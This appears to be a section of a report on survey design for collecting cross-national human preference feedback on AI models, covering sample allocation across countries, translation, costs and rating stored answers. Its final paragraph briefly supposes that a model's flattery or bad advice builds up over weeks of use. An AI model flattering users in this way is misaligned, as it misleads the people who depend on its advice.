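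A developer with money for 2,000 interviews could ask many people in a few countries or a few people in many. Suppose it picks k countries at random, asks n people in each, and wants the average across all countries, counted equally. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²/k + s²/(k × n))

where σ is the standard deviation between countries and s the standard deviation between people in the same country. In the student survey by Saucier and colleagues, questions about basic personal values corresponded to a σ of about 14 points, which makes s about 48.

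| Countries | People in each | Total interviews | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | ±12.5 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | ±6.5 points |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | ±4.4 points |
| 5 | 4,000 | 20,000 | ±12.3 points |

Ten times as many interviews in the same five countries barely improve the estimate, for the same reason that more ratings from one country don't help. The calculation also assumes that the countries were chosen at random, but Community Alignment's five countries include none in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. Its 233,319 comparisons could therefore be further from a global average than the table indicates.

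Every additional country has fixed costs, such as translation and finding a local recruiter. If adding a country costs as much as F interviews, the most efficient number of people per country is

n = (s/σ) × √F

That is about 34 people if F is 100, and about 108 if F is 1,000. When countries differ more on a question, the best number is smaller, and the developer should spend more on adding countries.

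These numbers are enough for a global average but too small for separate national scores. A margin of ±10 points within one country takes about 96 people answering the same question, and ±5 points takes about 384. In the YouGov survey, each of the 15,000 participants judged 20 of the 60 requests. If the same number of people were spread over 50 countries instead of five, each country would have 300 participants and about 100 answers to each request, for a margin of roughly ±10 points. So a study no larger than one Meta has already run could measure national preferences on 60 carefully chosen requests in 50 countries, though translating and recruiting for 50 countries would cost more.

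Countries also differ greatly in size. Hadfield and Konya suggest dividing a sample in proportion to the square root of population, which gives small groups more than their proportional share but still fewer interviews than large groups. If 1,000 interviews were split this way among three countries with 1 billion, 100 million and 10 million adults, the countries would get about 706, 223 and 71 interviews. A split proportional to population would give them about 901, 90 and 9.

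| Division of interviews | People asked in each country | Margin for all adults | Margin for the smallest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 901, 90 and 9 | ±3.1 points | ±33 points |
| By square root of population | 706, 223 and 71 | ±3.4 points | ±12 points |
| Equal | 333 each | ±4.9 points | ±5 points |

The square-root rule makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise and greatly improves the estimate for the smallest country. Equal samples suit a developer that wants a score for each country, but they are inefficient for a global average. In spring 2024, Pew interviewed about 1,000 people per country in most of the 35 countries it surveyed. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, weighting these responses by population reduces the effective sample size to about 40% of the total.

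### Asking the same thing in several languages

To compare countries, a developer needs people in each one to judge the same replies. For the YouGov survey, Meta had professional translators put each request and its replies into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Any difference in choices should then reflect the people, unless a translation made a reply sound colder or more formal than the original.

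Translated prompts also keep the home country's topics. Guo and colleagues found so few questions about social norms in existing datasets that they asked native speakers to write new ones, partly by searching for posts about culture shock. Such questions can reveal problems that an American might not think to test for. But an Arabic question about hospitality has no exact Japanese counterpart, so the answers can't show whether Egyptians and Japanese people want different things. A developer could use a shared set of translated prompts to measure differences between countries, and local prompts to find out what the shared set leaves out.

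A model's answers also change with the language. Models leaned less towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some leaned the other way in Hindi. If Indian raters judge translations of English answers, they may be rating replies that Hindi speakers might never receive. The seven-country study by Oh and colleagues used English conversations, and they warn that the results may not hold for Spanish in Chile and Mexico or Hebrew in Israel.

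### What does it cost?

Paying participants can be inexpensive. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so wages for 1,500 people cost roughly £16,000, or about £2 per conversation. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At PRISM's rate, 384 people in each of 50 countries would cost about £200,000 before recruitment fees, translation and staff, which is tiny compared with the revenue of a company such as OpenAI.

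Reaching people who are offline would cost more because somebody has to visit them, but the developer may not need to do this everywhere. As with mobile phones, it could use cheap online panels for people with internet access and send interviewers only to find those without it. It would then combine the two samples using official figures on internet use.

### Collecting feedback where people can't use the model

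Targeted collection can work even if a government bars foreigners from a model, as the United States did in June 2026, because raters only need to see the model's answers. HelpSteer3's raters, some of them in mainland China, judged stored answers from 17 models. A person in Nairobi could write a question, an employee with access could run it, and she could later choose between the answers. An interviewer could also read the answers aloud to someone without a phone.

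Whether this is legal would depend on the order. A ban on using a model may not cover reading its answers about wedding etiquette, but a government worried about dangerous capabilities might restrict those too. In that case, the developer could show people answers from an older model or one with downloadable weights. Preferences about tone, religion or family would probably carry over to the new model if the substitute can produce a similar range of answers, but this method would miss complaints about the new model's own habits.

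Stored answers also make it hard to study how a conversation develops. In PRISM, people replied to the model straight away, and their later messages depended on what it had said. A rater who waits a day for each reply is unlikely to continue for ten turns. Flattery or bad advice that builds up over weeks of use would not appear in a single answer.
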